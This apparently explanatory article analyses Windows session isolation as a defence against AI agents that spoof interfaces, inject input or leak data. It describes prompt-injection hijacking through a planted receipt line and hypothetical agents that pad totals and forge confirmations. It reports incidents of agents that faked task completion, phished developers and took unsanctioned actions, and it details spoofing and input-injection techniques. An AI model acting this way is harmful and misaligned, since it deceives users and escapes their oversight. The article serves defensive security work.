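# Session isolation as a defence against UI spoofing, input injection and data leakage by software agents

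## How programs share a screen, keyboard and clipboard, and why agents change the risk

Session isolation means running a software agent in its own operating-system session, separate from the one a person is working in. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or clicking and typing, to carry out a task. An agent that runs on a person's desktop can draw windows the person will see, send keystrokes to other programs, and read the screen and clipboard. Session isolation instead gives the agent its own account, desktop, clipboard and input. Windows has long used sessions to separate people logged on to the same machine, and since 2025 Microsoft has proposed them for agents too.

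Suppose someone asks an agent to file a month's expenses from a folder of receipts. The agent opens each receipt, reads the date and total, and types them into the employer's expense form. Meanwhile, the user pays a bill on a bank's website in another window on the same desktop. The agent takes screenshots to find the form's fields, and a screenshot of the whole screen includes the bank balance. When the user copies a payee's account number, the agent can read it because they share a clipboard. If the agent then copies a receipt total, the user pastes that total instead of the account number. If the bank's window comes to the front while the agent is typing, the digits can end up in the payment form. Any window the agent opens appears on the same screen as the bank's. The agent also runs under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can.

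None of this needs a bug in Windows. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced an experimental agent that works this way, Copilot Actions, which uses vision to "click, type and scroll like a human would".

### Accounts, sessions, window stations, desktops and windows

Windows controls what the agent and the user share in layers, the outermost of which is the account. Every program runs under an account. Files and most other objects have an access control list, which specifies who may use the object and how, and Windows checks the program's account against that list. By default, one user's programs cannot read or change another user's private data.

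A session is the set of processes and interface objects that Windows creates for one logon. (It is unrelated to a chat session with an AI model.) Tim Newton's *Sessions, Desktops and Windows Stations* (2007) explains that it holds all the windows, desktops and window stations of that logon. Two people logged on to the same computer have separate sessions, each with its own namespace, which its programs use to find one another's shared memory and similar objects. In Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (2007), Mark Russinovich used accounts in separate sessions as the example of a security boundary, which code and data cannot cross unless a security policy allows it. He wrote that a way around such a boundary is a security bug that needs to be fixed.

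A session contains one or more window stations, each with a clipboard, a table of short strings that programs share, and one or more desktops. According to Microsoft's *Window Stations*, each logged-on user's session has one interactive window station, always named WinSta0, and only it has the keyboard, mouse and display. The others are noninteractive, so they cannot show a user interface or receive input. Each window station has its own access control list, with separate rights for using the clipboard and reading the contents of the screen. Windows checks access when a program opens the window station, according to Microsoft's *Window Station Security and Access Rights*. A process must also be in the same session as a window station to attach to it, as Pavel Yosifovich notes in Scorpio Software's *Window Stations and Desktops* (2023).

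A desktop is the surface on which windows appear, and it contains windows, menus and hooks. The system and other programs control a window by sending it messages, such as "this key went down" or "close yourself". A hook is a procedure that lets one program watch or intercept messages bound for another program's windows. Microsoft's *Desktops* states that programs can send window messages only to programs on the same desktop, and that a hook receives only messages for windows on its own desktop. Only one desktop at a time is visible and receives the user's input. WinSta0 normally has three desktops: one for ordinary work, one for secure screen savers, and the Winlogon desktop for logging on. Windows also switches to the Winlogon desktop when the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del or when a prompt asks for administrator rights. Ordinary applications have no access to that desktop.

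The ordinary desktop is much more open. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 3*, a developer's post from 2007, lists who has full control of it by default: the system account, administrators, a group for programs with restricted rights, and anything that carries the identifier of the current logon. Every program the user starts carries that identifier and, according to Microsoft's *Window Station and Desktop Creation*, runs on the same desktop, so the expense agent and the bank's web page share it by default.

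A program running under a different account has a harder time reaching the user's desktop, even when it is started from within the user's session. By default, Windows puts it on a noninteractive window station with an invisible desktop. According to Microsoft's documentation of the *CreateProcessAsUserA* function, the program that starts it must name the user's desktop and change the access lists of both the desktop and the window station to put it on the user's screen. Account and session are therefore separate protections, since a program running under a different account can still share the user's desktop if given this access.

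The innermost object is the window, and it has no access list. *Practical Windows Sandboxing* calls this "a very unfortunate omission" from the first release of Windows NT and finds "little real security within a desktop". O'Reilly's *What Is a Window Station?* explains that a program may exchange thousands of messages with its windows in a short time, and checking permissions on each would slow everything down, so the designers put the check around the window station instead. Windows Vista added a partial check by giving every process an integrity level (low, medium, high or system) and blocking most messages from a lower level to a higher one. But most of a user's programs, including the agent and the browser, run at the same level, medium, and Russinovich was explicit that integrity levels are not a security boundary.

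### Why one user's programs trust each other

Speed explains the missing check on windows, but not why an email program can open a tax return. *Enforce POLA on Processes to Control Viruses*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, attributes this to access control based on user identity, in which any process acting for a person runs with that person's identity and therefore all their privileges. (POLA is the principle of least authority, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.) Such systems keep users from harming each other, but they do little to stop a user's own programs from using the user's permissions in ways the user does not want.

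Microsoft's Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for over 30 years, has defended this arrangement more than once. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), he responded to a complaint that any program running as the user could read the user's saved passwords. He argued that this was not a vulnerability, because anyone who lets a program run under their identity has handed over everything tied to that identity. In a later post under the same title, he responded to a report that one program could pose as another and steal clicks on its notifications. He replied that an ordinary desktop program can already intercept mouse clicks, or put its own code into the other program and change what a click does. He concluded, "By running a desktop app, you are trusting that they don't abuse that power." Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence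 Agents* (2026) describes the same assumption across Windows, macOS and Linux, which treat application code as trusted.

This trust caused problems when programs with different privileges shared a desktop. In 2002 a researcher showed that an ordinary program could take over a highly privileged service by sending messages to the service's window, an attack that became known as Shatter. In *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002), Microsoft accepted that the attack worked but blamed the services, because everything on the interactive desktop was a peer by design and a highly privileged service did not belong there. Windows Vista later reserved session 0 for services and put the first user in session 1. *Communication between Windows Services and Applications in Windows Vista and higher*, also from Microsoft, explains that messages from a user's application therefore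 never reach the services. Proposed session isolation for agents uses the same kind of separation to protect the user's programs from an agent.

In *Shatter-proofing Windows* (2005), Close, Karp and Stiegler of Hewlett-Packard considered giving every application its own session. They rejected the idea partly because of cost, since only the server edition of Windows then offered several displayable window stations, at about $1,000 against $300 for the desktop edition. They also feared losing the look and feel of Windows, including overlapping windows, which people like but which can attack each other through messages. They instead chose a lighter restriction that stops a group of programs from using windows outside the group. Their usability objection has less force for an agent than for a word processor, because a user who wants an expense claim filed has no particular need to see the agent's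 windows overlapping the bank's.

### What agents change

In Chen's argument, people decide whether to trust a program when they choose to run it. That is reasonable if the developer has written the program's behaviour in advance and the buyer can judge the developer. But much of an agent's behaviour does not exist yet at that point. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes it as "dynamic and often generated at runtime", with the model often writing new code for each request. The publisher of the expense agent may be reputable and still be unable to predict what the agent will type.

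The user is not watching closely either, because they handed over the receipts so that they could do something else. The agent also reads material that neither its publisher nor its user wrote. A receipt may come from a restaurant, a hotel, or anyone who can send a file that looks like a receipt. A conventional expense program would read the total from that file, but an agent may also follow an instruction written in it.

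Harm can then come about in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they make different demands on a defence.

- **The agent is mistaken.** It misreads the screen, takes the bank's payment form for the expense form, and types the total there. Nobody intended anything.
- **Someone misleads the agent.** Prompt injection is text or images in content the agent reads that it follows as instructions; NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term agent hijacking for an attack of this kind. A receipt might carry a line in tiny type telling the agent to copy whatever is on the screen into the comments of the claim.
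- **The agent pursues an aim its user does not share.** An agent whose training rewarded approved claims might pad a total and then show the user a false confirmation window. Nobody outside has to interfere for this to happen.

A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) similarly separates attacks such as prompt injection from the risk that uncompromised models pursue misaligned objectives. It lists models with deliberately planted backdoors as another category. For the desktop user, such a backdoor belongs with the third cause, because the agent again serves an aim that is not the user's.

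Separating an agent from the user limits what the agent can reach, whatever causes it to misbehave. A mistaken agent will go through a gap in the barrier if it happens upon one, but an attacker, or a capable agent with an aim of its own, may search for one. A barrier that is good enough against mistakes may therefore fail against deliberate attempts to get past it.

### Microsoft's claim and its five premises

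On June 2, 2026, Microsoft argued for sessions in a post that also introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system for applying a declared policy to an agent. Microsoft wrote that sessions separate the agent's execution from the user's desktop, clipboard, interface and input devices, and added, "This mitigates UI spoofing, input injection and cross-session data leakage". UI spoofing is showing a person a false window, prompt or screen state to mislead them about what they are seeing. Input injection is sending keystrokes, clicks or window messages to a program as if they came from the user; it is different from prompt injection. Cross-session leakage occurs when data from one session, such as clipboard contents or a screen image, becomes readable in another.

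The wording is modest, since mitigating an attack does not mean preventing it. Microsoft added that its sessions run under distinct user accounts and that the initial release would support only non-interactive sessions. An earlier preview feature, the agent workspace, also ran agents in a separate session, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*. Microsoft does not expect every agent to move out of the user's session. Its *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes an arrangement for AI-assisted coding in which the agent stays in that session and other controls limit it.

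In its strongest form, Microsoft's claim is that session isolation protects a user from an agent. Microsoft does not set out its reasoning step by step, but this form of the claim needs five premises. The first four together imply that the three attacks fail, and the fifth connects their failure to the user's safety.

1. The three attacks need objects that Windows holds in the user's session: the desktop and its windows, the input that reaches them, the clipboard and the contents of the screen.
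2. A process in another session, under another account, cannot reach those objects.
3. Nothing that the user or Windows shares back with the agent for the sake of the work, such as the folder of receipts or a view for supervising the agent, reopens the access.
4. The boundary between the sessions withstands attack, including attack by someone who is steering the agent or by the agent itself.
5. The harms that matter run through these three attacks, and not through the files, logins and network connections that the agent holds in its own session in order to do its job.

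## False windows and prompts: UI spoofing by an agent

UI spoofing depends on the user mistaking what one program displays for the output of another program, or for a program's true state. In the expense example, the agent might display a copy of the bank's login page or of the Windows password prompt. The user enters the password because they believe the request comes from the bank or Windows.

Phishing by message is one of several deceptions that resemble UI spoofing by an agent. The sender uses an email or a text and needs no program on the victim's computer. The email may link to an imitation website, which is a spoof, but the email itself is a false message in a genuine email program.

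Clickjacking tricks a person into pressing a genuine control that they cannot see. TU Wien Informatics, a computer science faculty in Vienna, gives the example of a phone game in which the player taps bugs. The game opens a transparent browser and places the bugs over the buttons the attacker wants pressed, so the player unknowingly operates the browser. Unlike a spoofed login page, which collects what the person types, clickjacking sends a real click to a program that acts on it. It usually still needs a false picture to hide the real control, so clickjacking and spoofing often occur together.

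False content can also mislead the agent instead of the person. In *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, Horne (2026) reported that the security firm LayerX got six AI tools to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game, without having to deceive the user.

### What a spoof requires

A program that spoofs another must be able to draw on the desktop the person is looking at. Its window must also be on top of the others or have the keyboard focus. Otherwise, the person will not see it or type into it. The program needs to know roughly what the person is doing, because a bank login that appears while they are editing a photograph may make them suspicious.

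*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) divides control of an Android phone's interface into four abilities: changing what the user sees, knowing what is on display, knowing what the user enters, and injecting input. An attacker can deceive a user without injecting input, but injecting it helps to hide the deception. The researchers' malicious app laid a false password box over Facebook's login screen, copied the password into the real box underneath and pressed the real login button. Because the user ended up logged in as expected, they had no reason to suspect anything.

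The app needed two permissions for this. One let it draw over other apps, and Android granted that automatically to apps from the official store. The other let it use the accessibility functions, which read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. The app had to trick the user into granting this second permission. An ordinary Windows program can keep its window above the others, make it transparent, and read the titles of other windows on its desktop without comparable permissions. An agent that works by taking screenshots, clicking and typing on the user's desktop therefore starts with abilities that the Android app had to acquire.

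### Overlays, imitation prompts and altered windows

An overlay is a window that one program draws over all or part of another program's window. *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes a malicious app that waits in the background until the user opens the genuine app, then comes to the front with its own login screen. In a subtler version, the malicious app lays a transparent input field over the genuine password field and leaves the rest of the genuine app visible. The paper also lists fake notifications that prompt the user for a password.

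An imitation prompt copies a request that the person is used to answering, such as one for a password or for permission to install something. It doesn't need a genuine window underneath it, but it does need a plausible reason for the request.

An attacker can also leave a genuine window in place and hide or alter what it shows. Fratantonio and colleagues covered an Android permission dialog except for its OK button, so the user pressed a real button without seeing what it authorized. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes a variant in which the attacker hides the real mouse pointer and draws a false one some distance away, so the user believes they are pointing at something harmless while the real pointer is over the Allow button.

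### How often people notice

Fratantonio and colleagues tested their attacks on 20 people, and told them the study was checking whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each person did two tasks twice, once under attack and once not, in random order. In one task, they pressed three buttons in what looked like a tutorial and then watched a video of about 20 seconds. During the attack, the three presses landed on hidden Android settings and gave the malicious app the accessibility permission. While the video played, the app installed a second malicious app behind it and gave it every permission. In the other task, the participants logged in to Facebook.

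None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. Two noticed glitches in the Facebook task, caused by bugs in the prototype. The researchers then explained the attack to these two and had them repeat the task, but they still could not tell the attack run from the attack-free one. The comparison with an attack-free run makes this good evidence that the false screens looked genuine. It is weaker evidence of how people behave when they have something to lose, because the participants used the researchers' phone and a test account, and the sample was small and came from a research institution.

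Android has changed since then, but newer attacks get around its defences. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the animations played when one app opens another, instead of overlays. It worked on Android 15 without any permissions, and all 20 people in the user study missed at least one variant. Beer and colleagues judged 76.3% of 99,705 apps vulnerable but found no sign that anyone was using the attack in the wild.

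The closest evidence for desktop computers is an experiment from early 2012, which Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues reported in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012). They paid 504 people to evaluate online games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, claimed to need extra software and showed an imitation of a Windows or Mac password prompt. Afterwards, 95 participants admitted that they had typed their computer's real password. The imitation of the Windows prompt for administrator rights was the most effective, with 57 of 192 people admitting this. In a follow-up with 199 people, 41 gave up their real password. Of the 158 who did not, only 63 cited possible password theft as a reason, while the rest had other reasons, such as not wanting to install new software.

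These figures depend on what people admitted, and some participants may have trusted a site that a university had sent them to. But the imitation also had limits that an agent's would not have. A web page can draw only inside the browser, so it could not convincingly dim the rest of the screen as the real Windows prompt does. It also had no access to the user's account name, and the empty name field made many participants suspicious. One Mac user displayed all open windows side by side and saw that the prompt was part of the browser. An agent running on the user's desktop under the user's account can read the account name and open a real window anywhere on the screen.

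### The trusted path

The older remedy for spoofing is a trusted path, a channel between the user and the operating system that no other program can imitate or intercept. It may be a key combination that only the operating system receives or a display that only the operating system can draw on, and Windows has both.

According to Microsoft's *How Interactive Logon Works*, Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles signing in, registers the key combination Ctrl+Alt+Del while the computer starts so that other programs cannot take it. A person who presses the keys can be confident that Windows drew the sign-in screen that follows, but a screen that appears without them could be fake. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns that if users do not have to press the keys, an attacker could install a program that looks like the sign-in box and captures the password.

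The protected display is the Winlogon desktop, which Microsoft calls the secure desktop when it shows prompts for administrator rights. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows uses it for these prompts by default, and only Windows processes can access it. Other programs therefore cannot cover the genuine prompt, press its Yes button or read what the user types into it. Windows dims the ordinary desktop while it waits for an answer. However, another Microsoft page on User Account Control describes a setting that lets accessibility programs turn off the secure desktop when a standard user gets such a prompt.

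Microsoft acknowledges that a program can still draw an imitation of the secure desktop on the ordinary desktop, and says the consequences depend on what the prompt asks for. If it asks only for a Yes or No, pressing Yes on the imitation gives the program nothing, because Windows never receives the answer. If it asks for a password, the program may capture the password, but having it does not by itself give the program administrator rights.

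A trusted path therefore works only if people notice when it is missing, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that Windows does not warn people against typing their password without first pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del, and that legitimate programs often ask for the password without that step. Outlook, for instance, may ask for it in an ordinary window. Warning marks have done little better. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019) reports a test in which Android gave overlays a conspicuous frame or texture, and 36% of 90 participants still did not realize they were under attack. *Using Hover to Compromise the Confidentiality of User Input on Android* (2016) cites an earlier study in which 42% of users carried on as normal, even though they knew an attack was possible and had a security indicator to warn them.

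Ctrl+Alt+Del and the secure desktop also cover only a few moments in a working day. A bank's payment page and an employer's expense form have no secure desktop, so even a user who knows all the rules cannot reliably tell a good copy from the original.

### When the agent cannot draw on the user's desktop

Session isolation works even if the user would not recognise a spoof. If the agent's windows appear on a desktop that the user is not looking at, the user will not see a fake copy of the bank's login page. The agent cannot put its window on top of the bank's, because Windows orders windows within one desktop. It also cannot see which window the user has open, which would be its best means of timing a spoof. It may still guess the timing from what task the user gave it and when, but the guess is of little use because the agent cannot draw on the desktop the user is looking at.

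Even a separate desktop within the user's own session hides the agent's windows from the user. On Windows, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to run its sandboxed commands on the user's visible desktop. A change titled *Use a private desktop for Windows sandbox instead of Winsta0\Default* moved them to a private one, because sharing the user's desktop created an unnecessary risk of spoofing and of interference with other windows. The description mentions no incident, so this was a precaution.

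An agent that draws its own false windows needs the user's desktop, which supports the first premise of Microsoft's argument, that the attacks need objects Windows holds in the user's session. But a spoof needs only a place on the user's screen, and a program in the user's session can provide one by displaying what the agent sends it. The web page in the 2012 experiment had no access to the desktop, yet it collected passwords through a rectangle inside the browser, a program the user trusted. Two cases show where this matters.

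**A false statement in the agent's chat window.** An agent may work in its own session while the user reads its messages in a chat window on their own desktop. If the agent pads a total and then writes that it filed every receipt correctly, it is lying but not spoofing the UI, because the user knows that the window and the statement are the agent's. Isolation does not help, since the chat window has to show the agent's messages wherever the agent runs. The agent would have little reason to forge a confirmation window if a false message were enough to hide the padded total.

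Even from an isolated session, an agent can spoof a system prompt if the chat program lets it format its messages freely. For example, it can send a box that copies a Windows password prompt, which the user may believe comes from Windows. Isolation confines the box to the chat window, but only the chat program can refuse to display it.

A user may supervise the agent through a live view of its desktop. If the agent draws a copy of the employer's "claim approved" page there, the user mistakes it for the real page, which counts as UI spoofing. Isolation does not prevent this, because the agent is drawing on its own desktop and the user has chosen to view it.

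Isolation helps somewhat against a false password prompt, because the prompt cannot leave the frame of the live view. An attentive user could work out that it belongs to the agent's session, but many would not. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe earlier work on "picture-in-picture" attacks, in which people trusted a false browser window drawn inside the page area of a real one. A live view that filled the screen would remove even the frame. The agent gets a password typed into the prompt only if the view passes on the user's keystrokes. The case may not arise in the first release of Microsoft's session isolation for MXC, which supports only non-interactive sessions, but Microsoft plans to add capabilities later.

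For spoofing, the first premise holds for windows that the agent draws itself, but not for false content that a chat window, live view or browser displays for it. Protection against that content depends on what the user and Windows share with the agent.

### Documented deception by agents

Agents sometimes deceive people. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception, which METR defines broadly to include any step to conceal an action.

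Most of the cases with published details involve deceptive text. Common Dreams relays users' reports of agents that pretended to have completed tasks or falsely claimed to have fixed code. These resemble the false statement in the chat window. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that one agent invented online personas and sent phishing emails to software developers. Running the agent in a separate session with an internet connection would not have stopped those emails.

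According to ZURB, a design company, Wiz Research showed in July 2026 that six coding assistants could display a harmless filename in an approval dialog while writing an attacker's login key to a different file. This is the nearest case to a false window, although the dialog itself was genuine. It is UI spoofing of the altered-window kind because the dialog misrepresented what the button would do. Moving the agent to another session would not correct the filename if the dialog still relied on information the agent supplied.

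None of these accounts describes an agent drawing a false window over its user's work, so the threat is inferred from what ordinary attackers do. Embrace The Red's *Spoofing credential dialogs on macOS, Linux and Windows* presents fake password boxes as a handy way to get a password once an attacker has a program running on someone's computer. Its author had written a fake network login screen some 26 years earlier, while learning to code. An attacker who steers an agent through a planted instruction is in much the same position, with a program already running under the user's account, and an agent that writes code can produce the password box itself. These similarities strongly suggest that an agent on a shared desktop could spoof a window, but they don't indicate how often agents will do so.

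## Keystrokes and clicks sent to other programs

Unlike a false window, which harms the user only if they act on it, input injection requires no action from the user. The receiving program responds to the agent's keystrokes, clicks or window messages as if they came from the user.

Prompt injection sounds similar but acts on the AI model, whereas injected input acts on a conventional program such as a browser, which simply registers a key press. One can lead to the other, as when an agent reads a receipt containing an instruction to pay a stranger and then fills in the bank's payment form. But a misled agent may also do its damage by email, without touching another program's window, and an agent that has read nothing hostile may still type into the wrong form by mistake.

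Agents that work through the screen routinely inject input. Windows treats typing a total into the employer's expense form and typing it into the bank's form as the same operation, even if the user asked for only one of them, and it keeps no record of the user's request.

### Three ways to operate another program

The Windows function SendInput is the closest imitation of a real keyboard. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, it inserts key presses, mouse movements and clicks into the keyboard or mouse input stream. Raymond Chen's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (The Old New Thing, 2010) describes it as a back door into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use. The calling program does not name a recipient. Higher layers of Windows deliver the keystrokes to the window with keyboard focus and the clicks to the window under the pointer.

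A program can instead post a message such as "this key went down" directly to a window of its choice, even one in the background. The message skips the input system, so the recipient may detect that it is fake. Raymond Chen's *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* (2025) compares this to a prank call, whose success depends on how easily the recipient is fooled. A program that checks whether the key is really down will find that it isn't. In Chen's *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient* (2011), a test program wrote characters into Notepad this way on a computer whose screen saver was set to start after one minute without input. Notepad accepted the characters, but the screen saver still started on time because the input system had registered no typing. A reader who commented on the 2025 post had found many other programs that accepted fake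 input this way.

The third route is an accessibility interface, such as UI Automation on Windows, through which a program makes its buttons and fields available to screen readers and similar tools. Another program can use it to find the button named "Submit" and press it without moving the pointer. Chen recommends UI Automation as the usual way to control another program, with SendInput as the fallback where the target supports UI Automation poorly. UI Automation also suits agents, since finding a button by name is more reliable than estimating its position from a screenshot.

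Windows marks keystrokes that come from SendInput, and a program can check for the mark. The mark would be of limited use to a bank that wanted to reject injected input, because it shows only that software produced the keystroke, not which software or whether the user wanted it. A browser that refused all such input would also shut out people who dictate text or use an on-screen keyboard.

### What the Shatter attack showed

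In the 2002 Shatter attack, an ordinary program used window messages to take over a highly privileged one. Chris Paget, who discovered the attack, explained in The Register's *Win32 API utterly and irredeemably broken* (2002) that Windows had "no mechanism for authenticating the source of a message". A program could not distinguish messages sent by Windows from those sent by a malicious program.

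This caused two problems. First, some messages could make the recipient run code chosen by the sender, with the recipient's privileges. In December 2002 Microsoft (2002) issued a patch for one such message and rated the flaw "Important". Second, a sender could operate the recipient's buttons and menus as the user would, which the patch did not address. *Exploits & Information about Shatter Attacks* (Paget, 2003), a conference talk, gave the example of a program that switched off antivirus software by pressing its "Disable" button. Paget concluded that neither the user nor the application could trust the interface, and that the attack was useful for more than gaining privileges. The second problem is more relevant to the user of an agent, because the agent already has the user's privileges and can make a payment just by pressing "Pay".

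As a remedy, Paget also proposed that Windows label each message with its source and let programs decide whether to accept it. Paget saw two obstacles: developers would have to rework their software, and the core of Windows might not track where messages came from.

Like Microsoft, a critic on the security mailing list Bugtraq blamed the privileged programs. Paget (2002) agreed that their makers were at fault, but replied that a privileged window on the user's desktop would be harmless if programs could not control each other through messages. The critic's view led to a workable fix for services, which can run without showing the user a window. The same fix cannot protect a bank's payment page, because the user has to see the page.

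### Why User Interface Privilege Isolation does not stop an agent

The partial check that Windows Vista added, based on integrity levels, is called User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI). In an example from Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for security flaws, a limited user's program runs at medium level and an administrator's program runs at high. UIPI lets the limited program send only a small set of permitted messages to the other's windows. It also blocks hooks. Microsoft's *ChangeWindowMessageFilter function (winuser.h)* explains that a program can let more messages through by adding them to the permitted list.

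UIPI also filters SendInput, so a program can send input only to programs at an equal or lower integrity level. When UIPI blocks the input, neither the function's return value nor its error code identifies UIPI as the cause. An agent may therefore proceed as if its input had arrived until it takes another screenshot.

Vista's other change, the move of services to session 0, protected a service's window even where UIPI was inadequate, as Google Project Zero notes.

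The agent and the browser normally both run at the medium integrity level, so an agent that types into a bank's payment form passes every check. Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista* confirms that windows at the same level can interact with each other.

The agent could run at a lower integrity level than the browser, much as Internet Explorer ran at the lowest level on Vista. UIPI would then keep the agent from typing into the bank's page, but also into an expense form in the same browser. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide *UIPI issues with UI and browser automation actions* covers this kind of failure, in which legitimate automation stops working because the two programs are at different levels. MXC's switch for blocking injection has the same drawback for an agent whose job is to click and type in the user's own programs.

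### The exemption for accessibility tools

UIPI stopped a screen reader running as an ordinary user from reading an administrator's window or pressing its buttons, so Microsoft added an exemption, uiAccess, for accessibility programs. According to Microsoft, a program with uiAccess can bring its window to the front, use SendInput on any program's window and read input at every integrity level.

To get the exemption, a program must request it, carry a digital signature that the computer trusts, and sit in a folder that normally only administrators can write to. The Old New Thing's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) justifies these requirements by the value of what they protect. But Windows does not ask the user for consent when it starts such a program, because the user may need the program to answer the question.

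A Google Project Zero researcher examined how this exemption affected Administrator Protection, a newer Windows feature that runs administrative tasks under a separate, hidden account. The researcher found nine ways around the feature, five of which stemmed from the design of uiAccess. Windows gave accessibility programs a high integrity level but ran them under the ordinary user's account, where the user's other programs could interfere with them. An ordinary program that took over an accessibility program could then take over an administrator's program on the same desktop, despite the administrator's program running under a different account.

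Microsoft has fixed all nine flaws, and accessibility programs no longer run under the ordinary user's account when Administrator Protection is on. An agent can type into the user's browser without any such flaw. Still, the findings are a reason not to rely on a separate account to isolate an agent that runs on the user's desktop, since programs under different accounts could still attack each other there.

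### How an expense total ends up in a payment form

Input can also reach the wrong program without an attack. Suppose the agent is using SendInput to type a total of 184.50 into the expense form, one character at a time. It has typed "18" when the user clicks at the end of the amount field in the bank's payment form, which already contains "60". The click moves the keyboard focus, so the remaining "4.50" goes into the payment form. The expense form now contains 18 and the payment form 604.50. If the agent then presses Enter to finish the entry, it may submit the payment.

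Sending the whole total in one call to SendInput would keep the digits together, because Windows does not mix the events in a call with the user's own input. But if the user clicks on the bank's window just before the call, all of "184.50" is typed there. OpenClaw, another agent that can control a Mac, sends one character at a time so that cancelling an action stops the text partway through.

Clicks can also land on the wrong target. jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex has to look at the screen, click, wait and look again. The user can move or switch windows between the look and the click. A click meant for the "Save" button on an expense form then lands on whatever is now at that position.

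Keys the user is holding down can also change what the agent types, because SendInput does not reset the keyboard first. If the user is holding Ctrl to copy a payee's account number when the agent types a 1, the browser may receive Ctrl+1, which switches to the first tab in most browsers.

An agent can check which window has focus immediately before it types, and check again afterwards. This makes it rarer for keystrokes to reach the wrong window, but the user can still click between the check and the keystroke. Posting a message to a particular window or using UI Automation avoids most of the problem, because the agent specifies its target. Neither method helps if the agent selects the wrong target, whether by mistake or because an attacker controlled the choice.

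Users have reported the reverse accident, in which an agent moves the focus while a person is typing. In *An agent finishing shouldn't silently change active window*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes typing to one agent when another finishes and its window takes over. The user worried about sending part of a command to the wrong agent. A reply called this a known bug that had been fixed in some cases but not this one. Putting the agents in another session would not necessarily prevent this, because the windows where the user talks to them would still share the user's focus.

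### Linux and macOS

X11, the window system that Linux desktops used for decades, is about as open as the Windows desktop. By default, any program connected to the display can read what the user types and send input to other programs. Paget nevertheless preferred X11 to Windows in 2003, partly because it flags events that one program sends to another, so the recipient can ignore them. However, an X11 extension meant for automated testing produces input without this flag.

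Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most major Linux desktops, routes all input through the compositor, the program that combines windows into the screen image. The compositor passes each keystroke to the window that has focus, and ordinary programs have no general way to send input to each other's windows. A program that needs to do so can use a portal, a system service that shows the user a permission dialog. Older X11 programs still run on Wayland desktops through a compatibility layer, where they can generally still send each other input.

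On macOS, a program needs the user's Accessibility permission before it can control other programs. Anthropic's setup instructions for its agent, Claude, show how this differs from Windows. On a Mac, the user must grant Accessibility so that Claude can click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording so that it can see the screen. On Windows, the user only has to turn on a switch in Claude's own settings.

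These permissions are useful against a program that has no legitimate reason to control others, but less useful against an agent that does, because the user has to grant the permission for the agent to work. The Accessibility permission also extends beyond the expense form. Once it is granted, macOS does not prompt the user again when the agent moves from one ordinary program to another, so any finer limit has to come from the agent's maker.

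### Agents on the user's own desktop

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agents that work on the same desktop as the user. Claude gained this ability on macOS in March 2026 and on Windows in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Codex, which already had it on macOS, added Windows support in late May.

Claude uses the screen as a last resort, after direct connections to services and its browser tools. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that this mode "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude asks before it uses each application, and Anthropic sets what Claude may do in it according to the type of application. Claude may only look at browsers and trading platforms, may click but not type in terminals, and has full control of most other programs. If the expense form and the bank are both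 in a browser, Claude therefore can't type into either with the screen tool and has to use a browser tool instead.

Anthropic also tries to keep the agent's input separate from the user's. Its desktop application can hide the user's other windows while Claude works, so Claude interacts only with the program the user has approved. On macOS 15 or later, Claude by default works in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and it generally waits if the user is typing. These measures deal well with the stray expense total. Anthropic still advises against giving Claude access to banking applications, and notes that an action in one program can affect another. For example, clicking a link in an email can open a browser the user has not approved.

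Codex can work in the background on a Mac, but on Windows it takes over the active desktop. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026) tells users to expect it to move the pointer, type and take over the foreground, and says it cannot run in the background while they use the same Windows session. Besides offering protection, a separate session could therefore let users carry on working.

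OpenAI leaves some of the checking to the user. Its *Computer Use*, written for the Mac version, recommends staying present for payments and cancelling the task "if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window", though Codex may already have typed something there by then. OpenAI also prevents Codex from operating terminals or its own window, because doing so could bypass OpenAI's security policies. If Codex could click "Allow" in its own window, it could approve its own requests.

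Codex can also work on a Mac after the user has locked it. It temporarily unlocks the computer, covers every display, and locks the computer again if it detects anyone using the keyboard or pointer. This prevents Codex and the user from typing at the same time, but it means they have to take turns using the Mac.

Most of these limits apply to the tool the model uses to click and type. An agent that can also write and run programs could write one that calls SendInput, and Claude's rule about browsers would not by itself stop that program. The controls on the agent's commands have to block it. OpenAI accordingly gives shell commands their own sandbox and approval settings, separate from app approvals.

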